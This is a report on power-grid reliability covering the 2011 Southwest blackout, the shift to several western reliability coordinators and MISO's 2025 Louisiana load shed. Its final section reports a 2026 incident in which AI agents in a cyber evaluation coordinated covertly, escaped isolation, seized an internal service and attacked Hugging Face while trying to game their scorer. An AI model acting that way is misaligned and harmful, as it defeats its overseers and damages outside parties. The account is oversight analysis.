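Operators had a much better chance to act before the line failed. Forty-four minutes earlier, IID's contingency analysis showed that if one Coachella Valley transformer failed, the other would rise to about 139% of its normal rating, well above the point at which its relays would disconnect it. The software marked this result in colour on a page that the operator had to open himself, and he hadn't opened it. No alarm sounded and no warning popped up on the screen.

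The warning concerned the loss of a transformer. IID's software could not properly simulate the loss of the 500-kilovolt line because it had almost no data on the grid beyond IID's borders. But more generation on IID's own 92-kilovolt network would have reduced the load on the transformers after either loss.

We can't be sure that IID would have acted if the operator had seen the result. IID's analysis had produced similar warnings on several days that summer, and each time IID had left the flows as they were. It planned to start more generators if a transformer failed.

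Other organisations had weaknesses of their own:

- WALC's state estimator had stopped converging more than half an hour before the blackout, so it had no contingency analysis. It told neither the coordinator nor its neighbours. The coordinator's software showed that several contingencies would violate limits in WALC's area, but its operators did not know that WALC couldn't see this.
- APS did not yet have a working state estimator or contingency analysis. It relied on a manual of contingencies studied in advance, which did not cover the combination of generators out of service that day.
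- The coordinator's real-time model gave the Coachella Valley transformers half the impedance that WECC's planning model did. The inquiry found that this produced an error of about 16% in their loading.

The impedance error probably doesn't explain the coordinator's inaction. More power flows through a lower impedance, so the error should have made the transformers look more heavily loaded than they were. Still, it is worrying that two models in one organisation differed by a factor of two on such important equipment, and the inquiry concluded that other values in the models might also be wrong.

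WALC's silence is the clearest failure of coordination. The coordinator had the information WALC needed, and one phone call from either side would have been enough to share it, but each side would have needed a reason to call. The inquiry recommended procedures and training so that operators would promptly report when they lost their analysis.

### Acting before or after the failure

Operators can change flows before a dangerous contingency occurs so that the grid would survive it, or they can leave flows as they are and plan how to respond afterward. The N-1 criterion allows some reliance on the second approach, because equipment can usually tolerate an emergency load for a while.

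A plan for after the loss is safe only if operators can notice the failure, decide what to do and finish doing it before the next element trips. On September 8 they could not:

| Next element to trip | Time available | Planned or attempted response | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coachella Valley transformers, after the 500-kilovolt line | Under 40 seconds | Start local generators | At least 10 minutes |
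| Ramon transformer, after the Coachella Valley transformers | About 4 minutes | Start local generators | At least 10 minutes |
| Path 44, after the 500-kilovolt line | Under 11 minutes | Start small plants near San Diego, ordered after more than 7 minutes | 10 to 20 minutes |

Even the four minutes before the Ramon transformer tripped were the result of a mistake. IID had set the transformer's relays to 207% of its normal rating instead of the intended 120%, at which it would have tripped almost immediately.

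Acting in advance costs money every time, while the failure it guards against is rare. The plants near the load may be more expensive to run, and on most days that summer IID would have had just enough time to start them after losing one transformer. The inquiry found at least two days on which it would not have had enough time. No transformer failed on the first, and the second was September 8, the day of the blackout. An operator who had relied on starting the plants after a failure all summer without trouble would have had little reason to distrust that plan.

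To assess what acting in advance could have achieved, the inquiry simulated the loss of the 500-kilovolt line with 600 MW more generation at the Imperial Valley substation and 600 MW less in Arizona. The load on the Coachella Valley transformers rose to about 166 MVA, or 111% of their normal rating. This was slightly above their emergency rating but well below the level at which the relays operated, so operators would have had time to reduce it further. The plants under maintenance in Mexico were connected to the Imperial Valley substation and had a capacity of just over 600 MW. If IID had known they were off, it could have run more of its own generation.

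### A Tv of practically zero

WECC said it had no IROLs because its philosophy was to operate only in conditions that engineers had studied, in which no single loss could start a cascade. By its reasoning, an IROL would arise only after something unexpected had happened, and operators would then have 20 minutes to correct a stability problem or 30 minutes to correct an overload.

The approach works if operators can tell whether the system is in a studied condition. On September 8, the major flows were within their studied limits, but the studies had left out IID's transformers, the automatic schemes and the plants under maintenance. The inquiry concluded that the limits of 1,800 MW for the Hassayampa-North Gila line and 2,200 MW for Path 44 were invalid, because the loss of one line had caused a cascade even though flows were well below both.

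It also found that the loss of the Hassayampa-North Gila line should have had an IROL with a Tv of essentially zero, because cascading began within seconds. Operators can briefly exceed a limit with a Tv of 30 minutes and then correct it, but they must never exceed one with a Tv of zero, so they have to plan enough local generation the day before and adjust flows before they reach the limit.

One could object that the inquiry measured the wrong time. Tv limits how long operators may leave the grid exposed, and the risk during that time depends mainly on how likely the line is to fail, not on how fast the cascade spreads afterward. By the inquiry's reasoning, many other IROLs might also need a Tv of zero, since instability usually develops in seconds.

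However, the 30-minute allowance makes more sense when operators can still limit the damage if the failure comes before the 30 minutes are up. Here they could not, and the line was known to trip, having last done so two months before. On any reading of the definition, any half-hour to correct the problem had to come before the line failed.

### What the recommendations changed

The inquiry made 27 recommendations. NERC's president, Gerry Cauley, followed up in July 2012 with a letter listing eight broader concerns about the West. WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response* describes 51 activities in reply, with completion dates from 2011 to 2015. WECC wrote that it had already made significant progress in many areas.

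Most importantly, the western coordinator accepted that IROLs could exist. Its new method, due to take effect in June 2012, treated a limit as a possible IROL if exceeding it could cause widespread harm or a chain of disconnections. One test for widespread harm was whether at least three additional facilities would exceed 125% of their emergency ratings. Another was whether voltage would fall below 90% at three or more facilities.

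Both tests counted only facilities in the official main grid, so they would have excluded the Coachella Valley transformers. The new method therefore depended on a separate recommendation that studies and real-time monitoring include any equipment that can harm the wider grid, whatever its voltage.

After the blackout, IID required operators to keep the contingency analysis results on screen at all times, began work on an audible alarm, and planned to raise the relay setting on the Coachella Valley transformers to 150% of their normal rating. It also corrected the mistaken setting on the Ramon transformer from 207% to 120%, but the inquiry warned that this made another cascade more likely because the transformer would now trip sooner.

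The national rules have since closed some of the gaps. Under IRO-002-7, coordinators again have to monitor ordinary operating limits as well as IROLs. Transmission operators have to report monitoring outages of 30 minutes or more, which would now cover a failure like WALC's. Under the new definition of an operating limit, operators also have to assess equipment ratings both before and after a simulated loss, which makes it harder to treat a moderate flow on a major path as proof of safety.

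Coordinators still have to decide which limits are IROLs, and wrongly leaving one out can remove the deadline for correcting a violation. In July 2024, NERC published a report with more comprehensive guidance on establishing and managing IROLs, according to MRO's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report Evaluates Revised Methods for Establishing IROLs*.

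## One coordinator or several: the western grid

The coordinator that gave no order in September 2011 was responsible for the entire Western Interconnection. Three coordinators shared it before 2009, and four share it now, so the West is a useful test of whether an interconnection should have one coordinator or several.

### What each arrangement offers

A single coordinator can study the whole grid at once and order any utility to act without first persuading another coordinator. It is also clear who must deal with an overload. In 2003, MISO would probably have learned sooner that the Stuart-Atlanta line was out if it, rather than PJM, had been Dayton's coordinator. But that day MISO also missed the loss of an Indiana line that had nothing to do with PJM.

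On the other hand, utilities cannot switch to another coordinator if the only one is expensive or unresponsive, and its mistakes affect the whole interconnection. In 2011, for example, WECC mistakenly believed that it had no IROLs. If several coordinators had been setting limits, one of them might have recognised the danger.

Several coordinators do not automatically back each other up, though. The Western Interstate Energy Board quotes NERC's rule that each area must have "one and only one" coordinator. If that coordinator fails, the utilities in its area lose their oversight, although fewer are affected than if a single coordinator covered the whole grid. A single coordinator can guard against losing a control room by building two, as WECC did in Vancouver, Washington, and Loveland, Colorado.

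Competition could keep fees down and make coordinators more attentive to their customers. But a utility that picks a cheap coordinator keeps the savings, while a cascading outage would also harm its neighbours. The board considered NERC's certification a bare minimum because it does not assess how well a coordinator does its job.

### From three coordinators to one, and then to four

WECC began merging the West's three coordinators in 2005. Its members wanted an organisation that dealt only with reliability and was not hosted by a utility or market operator. They also wanted one detailed model of the interconnection, one set of studies and one tool for planning outages. The merged coordinator started work on January 1, 2009.

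After the 2011 blackout, WECC split into two legally separate organisations. WECC continued to check whether companies in the region followed the standards, and the new Peak Reliability took over from it as coordinator. The settlement over the blackout included this separation and a large increase in staff, with 18 more operators.

The extra staff made Peak more expensive for the utilities that funded it. Personnel accounted for about 72% of its 2018 budget, and the board said the additional staff were the main reason the budget grew. These costs barely fall when a utility leaves. If utilities that pay half the fees leave and the budget stays the same, the remaining utilities' fees double.

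Alberta's system operator had stopped funding Peak on January 1, 2014, though it kept buying some services. In September 2017, a group of utilities called Mountain West announced plans to join the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which would also become their coordinator. In December, Peak agreed to explore running a power market with a subsidiary of PJM. The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) already ran a market in the West, and on January 2, 2018, it announced that it would leave Peak and become a coordinator itself.

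The board attributed CAISO's decision to Peak's market plan. RTO Insider's *CAISO to Depart Peak Reliability, Become RC* quotes CAISO officials as saying they took the step "reluctantly". But CAISO also offered its service to every balancing authority and transmission operator in the West, so Peak had a competitor for all of its customers. SPP soon made its own offer, and more than two dozen utilities expressed interest.

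A month after SPP's announcement, Peak said it would close at the end of 2019. Its funders had shown "overwhelming support" for closing, Peak said, according to Utility Dive. Seattle City Light (2018) announced in September 2018 that it had chosen CAISO as its next coordinator. NERC's chief executive, Jim Robb, called the transition "probably the single largest risk of reliability in front of us", Utility Dive reported.

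The new coordinators took over in stages. CAISO's service, RC West, started on July 1, 2019, with 17 organisations in California and Mexico, according to *California ISO’s Reliability Coordinator begins operations* (2019). On November 1 it expanded to a much larger area, bringing its coverage to 87% of the load in the western United States, Utility Dive reported. Peak shut down on December 3, when SPP became the last of the new coordinators to start work. NERC's *Reliability Milestone Reached in Transition to Multiple Reliability Coordinators* (2019) called this a significant accomplishment.

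BC Hydro became the coordinator for British Columbia, and Alberta's system operator kept that role in Alberta. A BC Hydro notice (2019) listed a fifth coordinator, Gridforce, but NAES's *Western Reliability Coordinator Transition Update* lists only four after Peak's closure.

The West had reversed part of its 2005 decision. Members had wanted a coordinator that no market operator hosted, but both coordinators in the western United States were now market operators. Peak itself had been about to give up some of its independence from market operators.

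### Five concerns from 2018

Before the handover, the Western Interstate Energy Board interviewed staff at NERC, WECC, Peak, CAISO and SPP and identified five things that could go wrong if the western grid had several coordinators.

The first was operating limits. The board wanted coordinators to agree on what counts as an IROL and how to determine limits. Coordinators also need a way to relieve an overload when the power causing it comes from another area. The West has had a plan for this since the 1990s, and SPP has administered it since 2020. According to the FERC staff white paper *Seams Coordination in the Western Interconnection* (2025), the plan covers only five transmission paths. Elsewhere, balancing authorities and transmission operators mostly use their own methods, so operators may cut similar power sales for different reasons in different places.

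In September 2024, RC West and SPP proposed extending the plan's software, the Enhanced Curtailment Calculator, to operating limits across the West. It would use real-time data to divide the relief needed for an overload among those contributing to it. By November 2025, the proposal had cleared one committee of the industry's business standards board but needed approval from another before it could go to FERC. In August 2026, the New Mexico utility PNM was still asking whether participation would be voluntary.

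Peak maintained the West-wide System Model, which used more than 169,000 measurements, and shared it with every balancing authority and transmission operator in the West. The board also feared that nobody would keep the model up to date after Peak closed, or that each new coordinator would switch off its view of areas it was not responsible for.

The coordinators planned for a common model from the start. Slides by Ashbaker, who worked on the transition at WECC, show each utility sending model changes to its own coordinator and CAISO exporting a model of the whole interconnection. The schedule in CAISO's *Reliability Coordinator West Oversight Committee* (2019) also shows a new data-sharing pool opening more than five weeks before Peak shut down its own.

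Coordinators can reach different results even with a common model. The utility PacifiCorp reports in CAISO's *Joint Market Seams Workshop* (2026), the slides from an August meeting with SPP, that the two coordinators' operational planning studies sometimes produce conflicting results. The coordinators might be using different forecasts, outages or contingencies. Portland General Electric asked for weather-dependent line ratings to be visible on both sides of a boundary. Without that, coordinators could repeat the 2003 confusion over Sammis-Star's rating.

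Planned outages raised a similar problem. NERC's standard for outage coordination applies within each coordinator's area, so coordinators need agreements with one another to handle outages that affect more than one area. Portland General Electric includes two neighbours' outages in its own studies, but in 2026 it still asked whether transmission operators or coordinators are responsible for resolving conflicts between outages across a boundary, and how markets learn of emergency outages on the other side. Those questions should have been settled in the nearly seven years since the handover.

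The board also expected some automatic remedial schemes to cross coordinator boundaries. Having a single coordinator had not prevented problems with these schemes in 2011, when one of WECC's violations was not knowing about the separation scheme at San Onofre. After the blackout, the coordinator improved how its contingency analysis modelled such schemes, and the board did not want to lose that progress. CAISO's slides show that its planning studies now take these schemes into account.

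Schemes can still become outdated. One can split the western grid into northern and southern parts to protect its stability. In August 2026, Utility Dive quoted Chris Sanford, a dispatcher at the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power agency in the Northwest, as saying he was worried that this scheme does not account for the growth of south-to-north flows. Hutchins and Zornes (2024), in *South to North Flows In the WECC*, reported that operators had seen such flows in winter and asked whether they were an "unstudied scenario". A single coordinator could overlook them too. The situation is uncomfortably similar to 2011, when engineers had not studied the conditions that led to the blackout.

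Finally, the board was concerned about oscillations, in which distant groups of generators swing against each other, sending power back and forth along the lines between them. They can start under apparently normal conditions and spread over a thousand miles or more, as they did in the outage of August 10, 1996. The board wanted coordinators to share their state estimates and train operators for such events. In 2026, neither PacifiCorp nor Portland General Electric listed oscillations among its concerns about seams. This may mean the coordinators have the problem under control, but individual utilities are also poorly placed to notice it.

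### When two coordinators disagree

PacifiCorp also complained that coordinators lack procedures for resolving disputes at their boundaries. This seems to contradict SPP's statement in the same slides that the most conservative action applies until the coordinators agree. SPP's agreement with its neighbours also requires the coordinators to talk during emergencies and disputes, and both sides review such events afterwards.

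Suppose two coordinators study the same line, and one finds that it would reach 97% of its emergency rating after a contingency, while the other finds 104%. The conservative action is to reduce the flow, but the coordinators still have to decide which utility reduces cheap generation and which one pays for expensive generation to replace it. PacifiCorp raised this question with the words "But who" after listing several possible remedies, from switching lines to cancelling maintenance.

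Sometimes it isn't clear which action is conservative. If reducing the flow on a line in one coordinator's area pushes power onto an overloaded line in the other's, each coordinator may think the other's remedy is the dangerous one.

Coordinators can agree in advance on how to handle recurring problems. SPP and RC West did this for Path 80, a group of lines in Montana where unplanned northward flows can cause overloads during outages. Under their joint guide, both coordinators first confirm that they see the overload. The guide then lists measures such as cutting power sales and recalling equipment from maintenance, with load shedding as the last resort. If operators have to change generation, each party's share depends on how much it has contributed to the problem in the past. The parties review the guide every year. This is a good solution for a known problem, but the 2003 and 2011 blackouts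 both involved combinations of failures that nobody had planned for.

### Did reliability change?

The record is too short to show whether the West became more or less reliable. The single coordinator had one major cascade in almost 11 years. If that was the true average rate, seven years without one would occur by chance slightly more than half the time. Even a perfect record since 2019 would therefore be weak evidence that several coordinators work as well as one.

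Other events mostly tested whether the West had enough power. During the heat wave of August 2020, CAISO started rolling blackouts. RTO Insider reported that RC West praised its members for working together, but this is not an independent assessment. On July 20, 2026, SPP's new western balancing area declared the highest level of energy emergency. *A Near-Blackout in Southwest Power Pool West* (Energy Bad Boys, 2026), from a newsletter critical of wind and solar power, attributes the emergency to high demand, low wind and solar output and the failure of a coal unit, and argues that imports probably prevented blackouts. If so, power at least continued to cross the area's boundaries when it was needed.

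### New markets on top of the old boundaries

Since 2019, the bigger changes have come from markets. On April 1, 2026, SPP expanded its regional transmission organisation into the West, with 25 utilities in seven states. CAISO is extending its real-time market to the day ahead, and SPP plans to open a rival market, Markets+, on October 1, 2027. SPP expects BC Hydro and its trading company, Powerex, to be among the first participants, so BC Hydro, which is its own reliability coordinator, would take part in a market run by another coordinator.

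SPP says Markets+ will not change which organisations are responsible for reliability, and calls the new market boundaries "purely economic". That is correct about who can give orders, but power flows over every available path, so power scheduled in one market also flows over lines in the other. FERC's staff warned that the resulting congestion could affect operating limits, including IROLs, when the grid is under stress.

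CAISO illustrated this with a small model network. Market A finds the cheapest schedule that keeps one of its lines exactly at its limit, at a cost of $2,535 an hour. Market B, which does not monitor that line, adds 9.4 MW to it. To remove the overload, A has to shift 12.66 MW from a generator that costs $20 per megawatt-hour to one that costs $35, which costs A another $190 an hour even though B's schedule caused the overload. If A had no generator in the right place, the coordinators would have to find another remedy.

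Within one market, software can do this automatically. PNM told the August workshop that the existing western market finds a new solution every 15 minutes and adjusts generators every five. Between markets, operators will rely more on agreements, calls between coordinators and curtailments that take minutes to carry out. PNM warned that conditions may change before a curtailment takes effect. The new markets could therefore give coordinators more work even if their boundaries stay the same.

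FERC's staff found that the West had no "cohesive, binding framework" for coordinating the use of its lines. In July 2026, FERC (2026) ordered CAISO and SPP to report jointly by September 30 on their progress, plans and remaining disagreements. Powerex (2026) expects each market to make its own rules for its internal boundaries, and the two markets to negotiate agreements for the boundary between them. According to *Managing Seams* (Doying, Angell and Satyal, 2025), Western Resource Advocates, an environmental group, would ideally like a single market for the whole West.

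That boundary is not settled yet. Bonneville had planned to join Markets+, but *Bonneville eyes switch to CAISO’s EDAM from Southwest Power Pool’s Markets+* (Howland, 2026) reported in September that Bonneville was considering CAISO's market instead if CAISO met its governance conditions. Bonneville's spokesman said in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Westerners Don’t Want Their Utilities Tied To California’s Power Market, Poll Shows* that it expects to publish a draft decision in December. CAISO and SPP therefore have to negotiate rules for their shared boundary before they know where much of it will run.

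## An order to cut off customers: Louisiana, May 2025

On May 25, 2025, MISO found that flows in southeast Louisiana violated an IROL, a limit beyond which one failure can start a cascade. It ordered two utilities, Entergy and Cleco, to cut off a combined 600 MW of customer demand, and about 100,000 customers lost power. The coordinators in 2003 and 2011 never gave such an order before the cascade. No cascade followed in Louisiana, but nobody can be certain that the order prevented one.

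### Half the local generation was out

The problem arose in Amite South, an area that includes New Orleans. It is a load pocket, which means it cannot import enough power to meet demand without its local plants. Four major lines lead into Amite South. In March a tornado damaged one of them, the 500-kilovolt Nelson-Richard line, which did not return to service until May 27.

Many power plants were also unavailable. MISO's *May 25 Transmission Load Shed Event* (2025), a presentation to the state's utility regulator, lists four units totaling 2,654 MW on planned maintenance and eight totaling 3,867 MW on unplanned outages. Six of the eight unplanned outages began between May 21 and May 25. Other units were running below capacity, which removed another 1,100 MW. In October, staff of the regulator, the Louisiana Public Service Commission, reported at its *B&E Open Session* (2025) that more than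 half of all generation in Amite South itself had been out.

MISO initially also blamed the weather, saying in a statement quoted by the American Public Power Association that high temperatures had led to higher-than-expected demand. Entergy's *May 2025 Load Shed After Action Report* (2025) disputes this, stating that temperatures were close to the forecast and that forecast errors played no part. If Entergy is right, MISO had less reason to be surprised.

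Entergy's account of its own plants also changed. It first said that its offline nuclear plants were not a major factor, RTO Insider (2025) reported. In August it wrote that the Waterford 3 nuclear plant and another unit, both on planned maintenance, could have helped prevent the power cuts or made them smaller.

### The afternoon by the clock

On May 22, Entergy warned MISO about possible congestion and proposed switching some lines to redirect the power. MISO agreed and confirmed the plan early on May 25. At 12:56 p.m. it told Entergy that the plan "relieves the constraint entirely", so they would not have to shed load.

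| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:59 | MISO tells Entergy that it is declaring a transmission emergency but requests no action |
| 4:00 | A MISO study identifies an IROL |
| 4:04 | MISO asks Entergy to study the switching plan again |
| 4:20 | MISO orders Entergy to shed 500 MW |
| 4:25 | Entergy asks about the switching plan and learns that it will not work |
| 4:30 | MISO orders Cleco to shed 100 MW |
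| 4:33 | Entergy begins to disconnect customers |
| 4:53 | MISO tells Entergy that the predicted overload has fallen below the emergency threshold |
| 5:50 | MISO begins to allow reconnection |
| 8:00 | MISO ends the emergency |
| 10:41 | Entergy's last affected customers have power again |

Most of these times come from Entergy, and the organisations' records don't match exactly. MISO puts its first order at 4:21. Cleco said it received its order at 5:00, half an hour later than MISO's figure.

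When MISO gave the order, Entergy's software still showed the switching plan working, but MISO's latest studies showed that the switching would cause voltage problems. MISO's model represents all the utilities in its territory in full, while Entergy's simplifies neighbouring utilities. This mismatch between models resembles those of 2003, but it was between a coordinator and a utility under its authority.

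Entergy carried out the switching after all at 6:18, to help restore power. Some customers were still disconnected then, so this doesn't prove the switching would have worked two hours earlier. But Entergy had relied on the plan for three days, and it now intends to ask MISO to test such proposals when it submits them.

### A limit created during the emergency

No line was overloaded when MISO gave the order. Its software predicted that if the 500-kilovolt Franklin-McKnight line failed, the 230-kilovolt Barker Corner-Bogalusa line would exceed 125% of its emergency rating. MISO's *Transmission System Emergency* (2023), a version of its procedure from two years before the event, describes what its engineers do next:

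1. They simulate the first failure.
2. They assume that the most overloaded element, or the point with the lowest voltage, also drops out, and recalculate the flows.
3. They repeat this until nothing exceeds 125% of its emergency rating and all voltages are within emergency limits.
4. If the simulated chain cuts off 1,000 MW of demand or more, they declare a "temporary IROL".

Suppose the example city imports 1,400 MW. Losing A would load B to 127% of its emergency rating, so the engineers would assume that B fails too, and then C. The city would lose all 1,400 MW, and MISO would declare a temporary IROL.

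MISO is the only coordinator that establishes IROLs in real time, according to a 2024 NERC report quoted by Entergy. The practice addresses a weakness exposed in 2011, when nobody had studied the combination of outages that made the Southwest vulnerable. But utilities can't plan ahead for a limit that is set the same day, and Entergy's system normally had no IROLs.

It is unclear what MISO's study found. According to MISO's slides, the study identified an IROL. According to Entergy, the calculation did not solve, and under the procedure MISO also treats an unsolved case as a temporary IROL. A calculation may fail to solve because the simulated voltage collapses or because of a numerical problem. If Entergy is right, MISO acted on a calculation that produced no result, which is weaker evidence than a simulated cascade.

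### Missing the 30-minute limit

Operators had 30 minutes to correct the violation. They missed the deadline, but by how much depends on when the clock started.

| Start of the 30 minutes | Deadline | Delay at 4:53 |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00, when the study identified the IROL | 4:30 | 23 minutes |
| 4:15, if a 15-minute study began at 4:00 | 4:45 | 8 minutes |
| 4:20, when Entergy received the order | 4:50 | 3 minutes |

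Under the 2023 procedure, the clock starts when engineers identify the IROL or when the 15 minutes allowed for their study run out. Lane Sisung, a consultant to the commission's staff, said in October that it starts earlier, when the predicted loading first reaches 125%, so the study can use up half the time. By either account, MISO spent much of the available time before it called the utilities.

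It's also unclear who was responsible for the delay. NERC requires the coordinator to end an IROL violation in time, either by acting itself or by directing others to act. A separate rule forbids transmission operators from operating outside an "identified" IROL for longer than the limit allows. Entergy argues that a temporary IROL doesn't count as identified, especially since MISO didn't tell it that day that one existed. This is a fair point about Entergy's legal duty, but the grid is at risk during a violation whether or not the rule applies to Entergy.

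### Finding 500 MW to disconnect

MISO ordered load shedding "in the Slidell and New Orleans areas" but named no substations. Entergy's distribution centre, which normally carries out load shedding, replied that Cleco controlled Slidell. The centre's load-shedding tool also didn't have 500 MW available.

Entergy's transmission operators had passed on the order word for word because they thought NERC's rules required it. They weren't sure whether they could question it, though the engineers who drafted the rule had explained that utilities may question an instruction. Three-part communication confirms that the recipient heard an order correctly, but not that the order is specific enough to carry out.

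By 4:39, the distribution centre had disconnected 75 MW in six minutes. At that rate, 500 MW would have taken 40 minutes, so the transmission operators took over and opened breakers on high-voltage lines. This was faster but less selective, because only the distribution centre could use Entergy's list of hospitals and other priority customers to decide whom to spare. Entergy eventually shed 458 MW.

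A more precise order might have spared some customers. MISO's procedure contains a formula for targeted load shedding:

load to shed = relief needed on the line / shift factor

The shift factor is the reduction in the line's flow for each megawatt of demand disconnected at a given place. If operators need 60 MW of relief, they have to cut 300 MW where the factor is 0.2 but only 150 MW where it is 0.4. The procedure lets operators use their own judgement when there is no time for this calculation. Entergy has asked MISO to supply a list of suitable substations and their shift factors with future orders.

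### Could MISO have avoided the cut?

MISO told New Orleans officials that it had ordered the cut as a last resort, and it had already tried some milder measures. According to *IMM Quarterly Report* (Milton, 2025), a presentation by MISO's independent market monitor, MISO gained access to plants' emergency output and curtailed power sales between the Tennessee Valley Authority and Southern Company. But several plants did not raise their output as instructed. MISO also started a generator that day, which increased the flow on the critical line. The commission's staff found that another plant, which MISO had not started, could have helped slightly.

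Critics also asked why MISO had approved so much maintenance. MISO replied that it had studied and approved the planned outages, and that owners usually finish preparing their plants for summer in late spring. The commission's staff agreed that the planned outages alone were not a problem. Entergy said MISO had never asked it to reschedule them. It also said MISO's market rules encourage owners to spread long outages across two seasons, which can push maintenance outside the mildest months.

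The case for using interruptible customers first is stronger. They have agreed to have their supply curtailed when the grid is short of capacity. MISO's procedure lists them and other demand that can be reduced before ordinary customers, although it doesn't require operators to try every option. According to Milton, MISO did not call on the available demand-side resources because it had not determined which were in useful locations. Entergy also had interruptible customers, but their contracts require advance notice.

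Half an hour was too short to find the customers whose disconnection would reduce the overload, but operators had longer. Sisung told the commission that the predicted overload had been rising since about 10 a.m. In that time, MISO could have found those customers, or at least asked the public to use less air conditioning. It did neither, and its slides describe transmission emergencies as happening "very quickly with no public declarations".

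Axios' *Entergy, grid operator promise earlier warnings after Memorial Day weekend outages* (2025) reported that the utilities had known about the strain for at least 48 hours. This seems doubtful for Cleco, because the commission's staff found that Cleco first heard about possible load shedding when it received the order. Entergy knew about the congestion but believed it had a solution. MISO later admitted to its board that it should have done more to convey the danger, according to RTO Insider's *MISO Says Public Communication Needs Work After NOLA Load Shed* (2025).

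### Judging a blackout that did not happen

MISO told the commission that without the order, cascading outages "may have resulted". For that to happen, the Franklin-McKnight line would have had to fail and its failure would have had to start a cascade. Engineers can only estimate how likely the line was to fail, but they can test whether its failure would have started a cascade by rerunning the study on the saved data, as investigators did after the 2003 and 2011 blackouts.

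A rough calculation shows how much this probability matters. Suppose the order cut 550 MW for three hours, so customers lost 1,650 megawatt-hours. If it prevented a blackout of 5,000 MW lasting 12 hours, the time San Diego needed to recover in 2011, it saved 60,000 megawatt-hours. By this measure, the order was worthwhile only if the chance of that blackout was above about 1 in 36. For a day-long blackout as large as that of 2003, the threshold would be about 1 in 900. A line that fails at random twice a year has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of failing in any given four hours, which is below both thresholds.

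The order is easier to justify than it looks from these numbers, which leave out a lot. Lines are more likely to fail on a hot afternoon when other equipment is already out. An uncontrolled blackout can also damage equipment and cut off hospitals that operators would have spared, so each lost megawatt-hour does more harm. An operator can't estimate all this in twenty minutes, which is why the industry uses fixed limits. I therefore think MISO had good reason to follow its limit that afternoon, but it's less clear that the limit was set at the right level.

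The commission's staff proposed two thresholds, for example an alarm at a predicted 125% of the emergency rating and load shedding only at 150%. Entergy also questioned MISO's threshold because a NERC standard bars protective relays from disconnecting a line below 150%. However, an overheated line can sag into a tree at any relay setting, and Sisung himself said a line at 150% would not last long. With a higher threshold, operators would have to rely more on shedding load after a failure, and on May 25 relief came 33 minutes after the order.

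An alarm at 125% would not have given much more warning either, because MISO declared the emergency at about that point. A first threshold of 110% might have helped more, since Sisung thought the predicted loading had reached that level by 10 a.m. or noon.

### Who answers for the order

Entergy apologised to its customers but stressed that MISO had ordered the outage and given it too little notice. Its outage map and app slowed down as customers looked for information, and people outside the company raised concerns before some of its key staff knew what was happening. In a letter published by Biz New Orleans, the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, criticised Entergy and others for being quick to blame MISO.

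State regulators mostly blamed MISO too. Audacy's *Public service commissioner demands answers from MISO* reported that Commissioner Eric Skrmetta said neither utility had "screwed up" or lost generation before the event. He was wrong about the generation, because Entergy's River Bend nuclear plant had shut down four days earlier due to a leak. The regulators also planned to compel testimony, according to The Hayride's *Louisiana utility regulators to subpoena MISO officials about load shedding*.

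The commission can question MISO, but its staff found that it cannot hold MISO accountable for load shedding. They recommended counting this lack of accountability against MISO when the commission assesses whether utilities should remain members. Sisung said that utilities can comment on MISO's threshold but MISO makes the final decision. NERC and FERC can penalise a coordinator only for breaking a rule. Under IRO-001-4, a coordinator can be penalised for failing to give a necessary order but not for giving an unnecessary one, so no regulator is clearly responsible for deciding whether a lawful power cut was worth the harm it caused.

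The event was the third time in eight weeks that a coordinator had ordered load shedding in the region, though MISO called it "extremely rare". On April 2, after storms and the loss of a key line, MISO ordered cuts in both its own area and SPP's. Only 27 MW of the cuts were in MISO's southern region, and the market monitor praised MISO's operators. On April 26, SPP's part of northwest Louisiana had a load-shedding event, and in July SPP (2025) published a report on the causes and its response. Cuts to relieve an IROL are less common. Entergy counts only one other such cut, in April 2014, on its system since it joined MISO.

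Most of the changes after May 25 were still plans or proposals at the end of 2025. Entergy intended to add more of Cleco's equipment to its model, call on interruptible customers earlier and warn its communications staff without waiting for MISO. MISO was reviewing its public warnings and planned to start studying load pockets in 2026, according to the Alliance for Affordable Energy's *May 25 Outage After Action Report* (2025). Entergy had also proposed several lines to bring more power into Amite South, but by October the commission had approved only one.

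On May 26, the day after the power cuts, MISO issued a precautionary alert for its southern region at 10:45 a.m., the switching plan was already in place, and nobody had to shed load. This gives some idea of what earlier action can achieve, but River Bend also returned to service that day, so the alert and the switching don't fully explain the better outcome.

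## What a supervisor of AI agents could see, limit and order

MISO could give its order in Louisiana because it knew which companies ran the grid, received their measurements, had a limit to compare them with and could phone someone able to disconnect customers. A supervisor of AI agents run by many organisations would need an equivalent of each. In late 2026, some companies have these equivalents for their own agents, but they share very little with one another.

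An AI agent is a program built around a language model. It plans a step, carries it out with software tools, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government, distinguish three settings by how much common governance the agents share:

- Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can stop them all.
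- Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and none of them can control all the agents alone.
- In open environments, agents meet on public infrastructure without a central authority.

The North American grid resembles the federated setting, except that its rules are legally binding. But agents can leave the setting where they started. In July 2026, agents that one company ran in a closed test broke into another company's systems.

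### Who knew what in July 2026

OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol did some of it.

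OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, which they could pass only by cheating.

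The timeline below draws on OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | What happened | What the companies knew | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An alert goes off in OpenAI's research network | Responders trace it to ExploitGym agents using a message board, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | OpenAI |
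| July 5 | OpenAI investigates the failure of an internal service | Responders find that agents had gained administrator control of the service, and take it offline | OpenAI |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | The leaders responsible for incident response don't know about the message board or its significance | OpenAI |
| July 8 to 10 | Agents reach the internet and find exposed credentials of Hugging Face users | Neither company has noticed | OpenAI |
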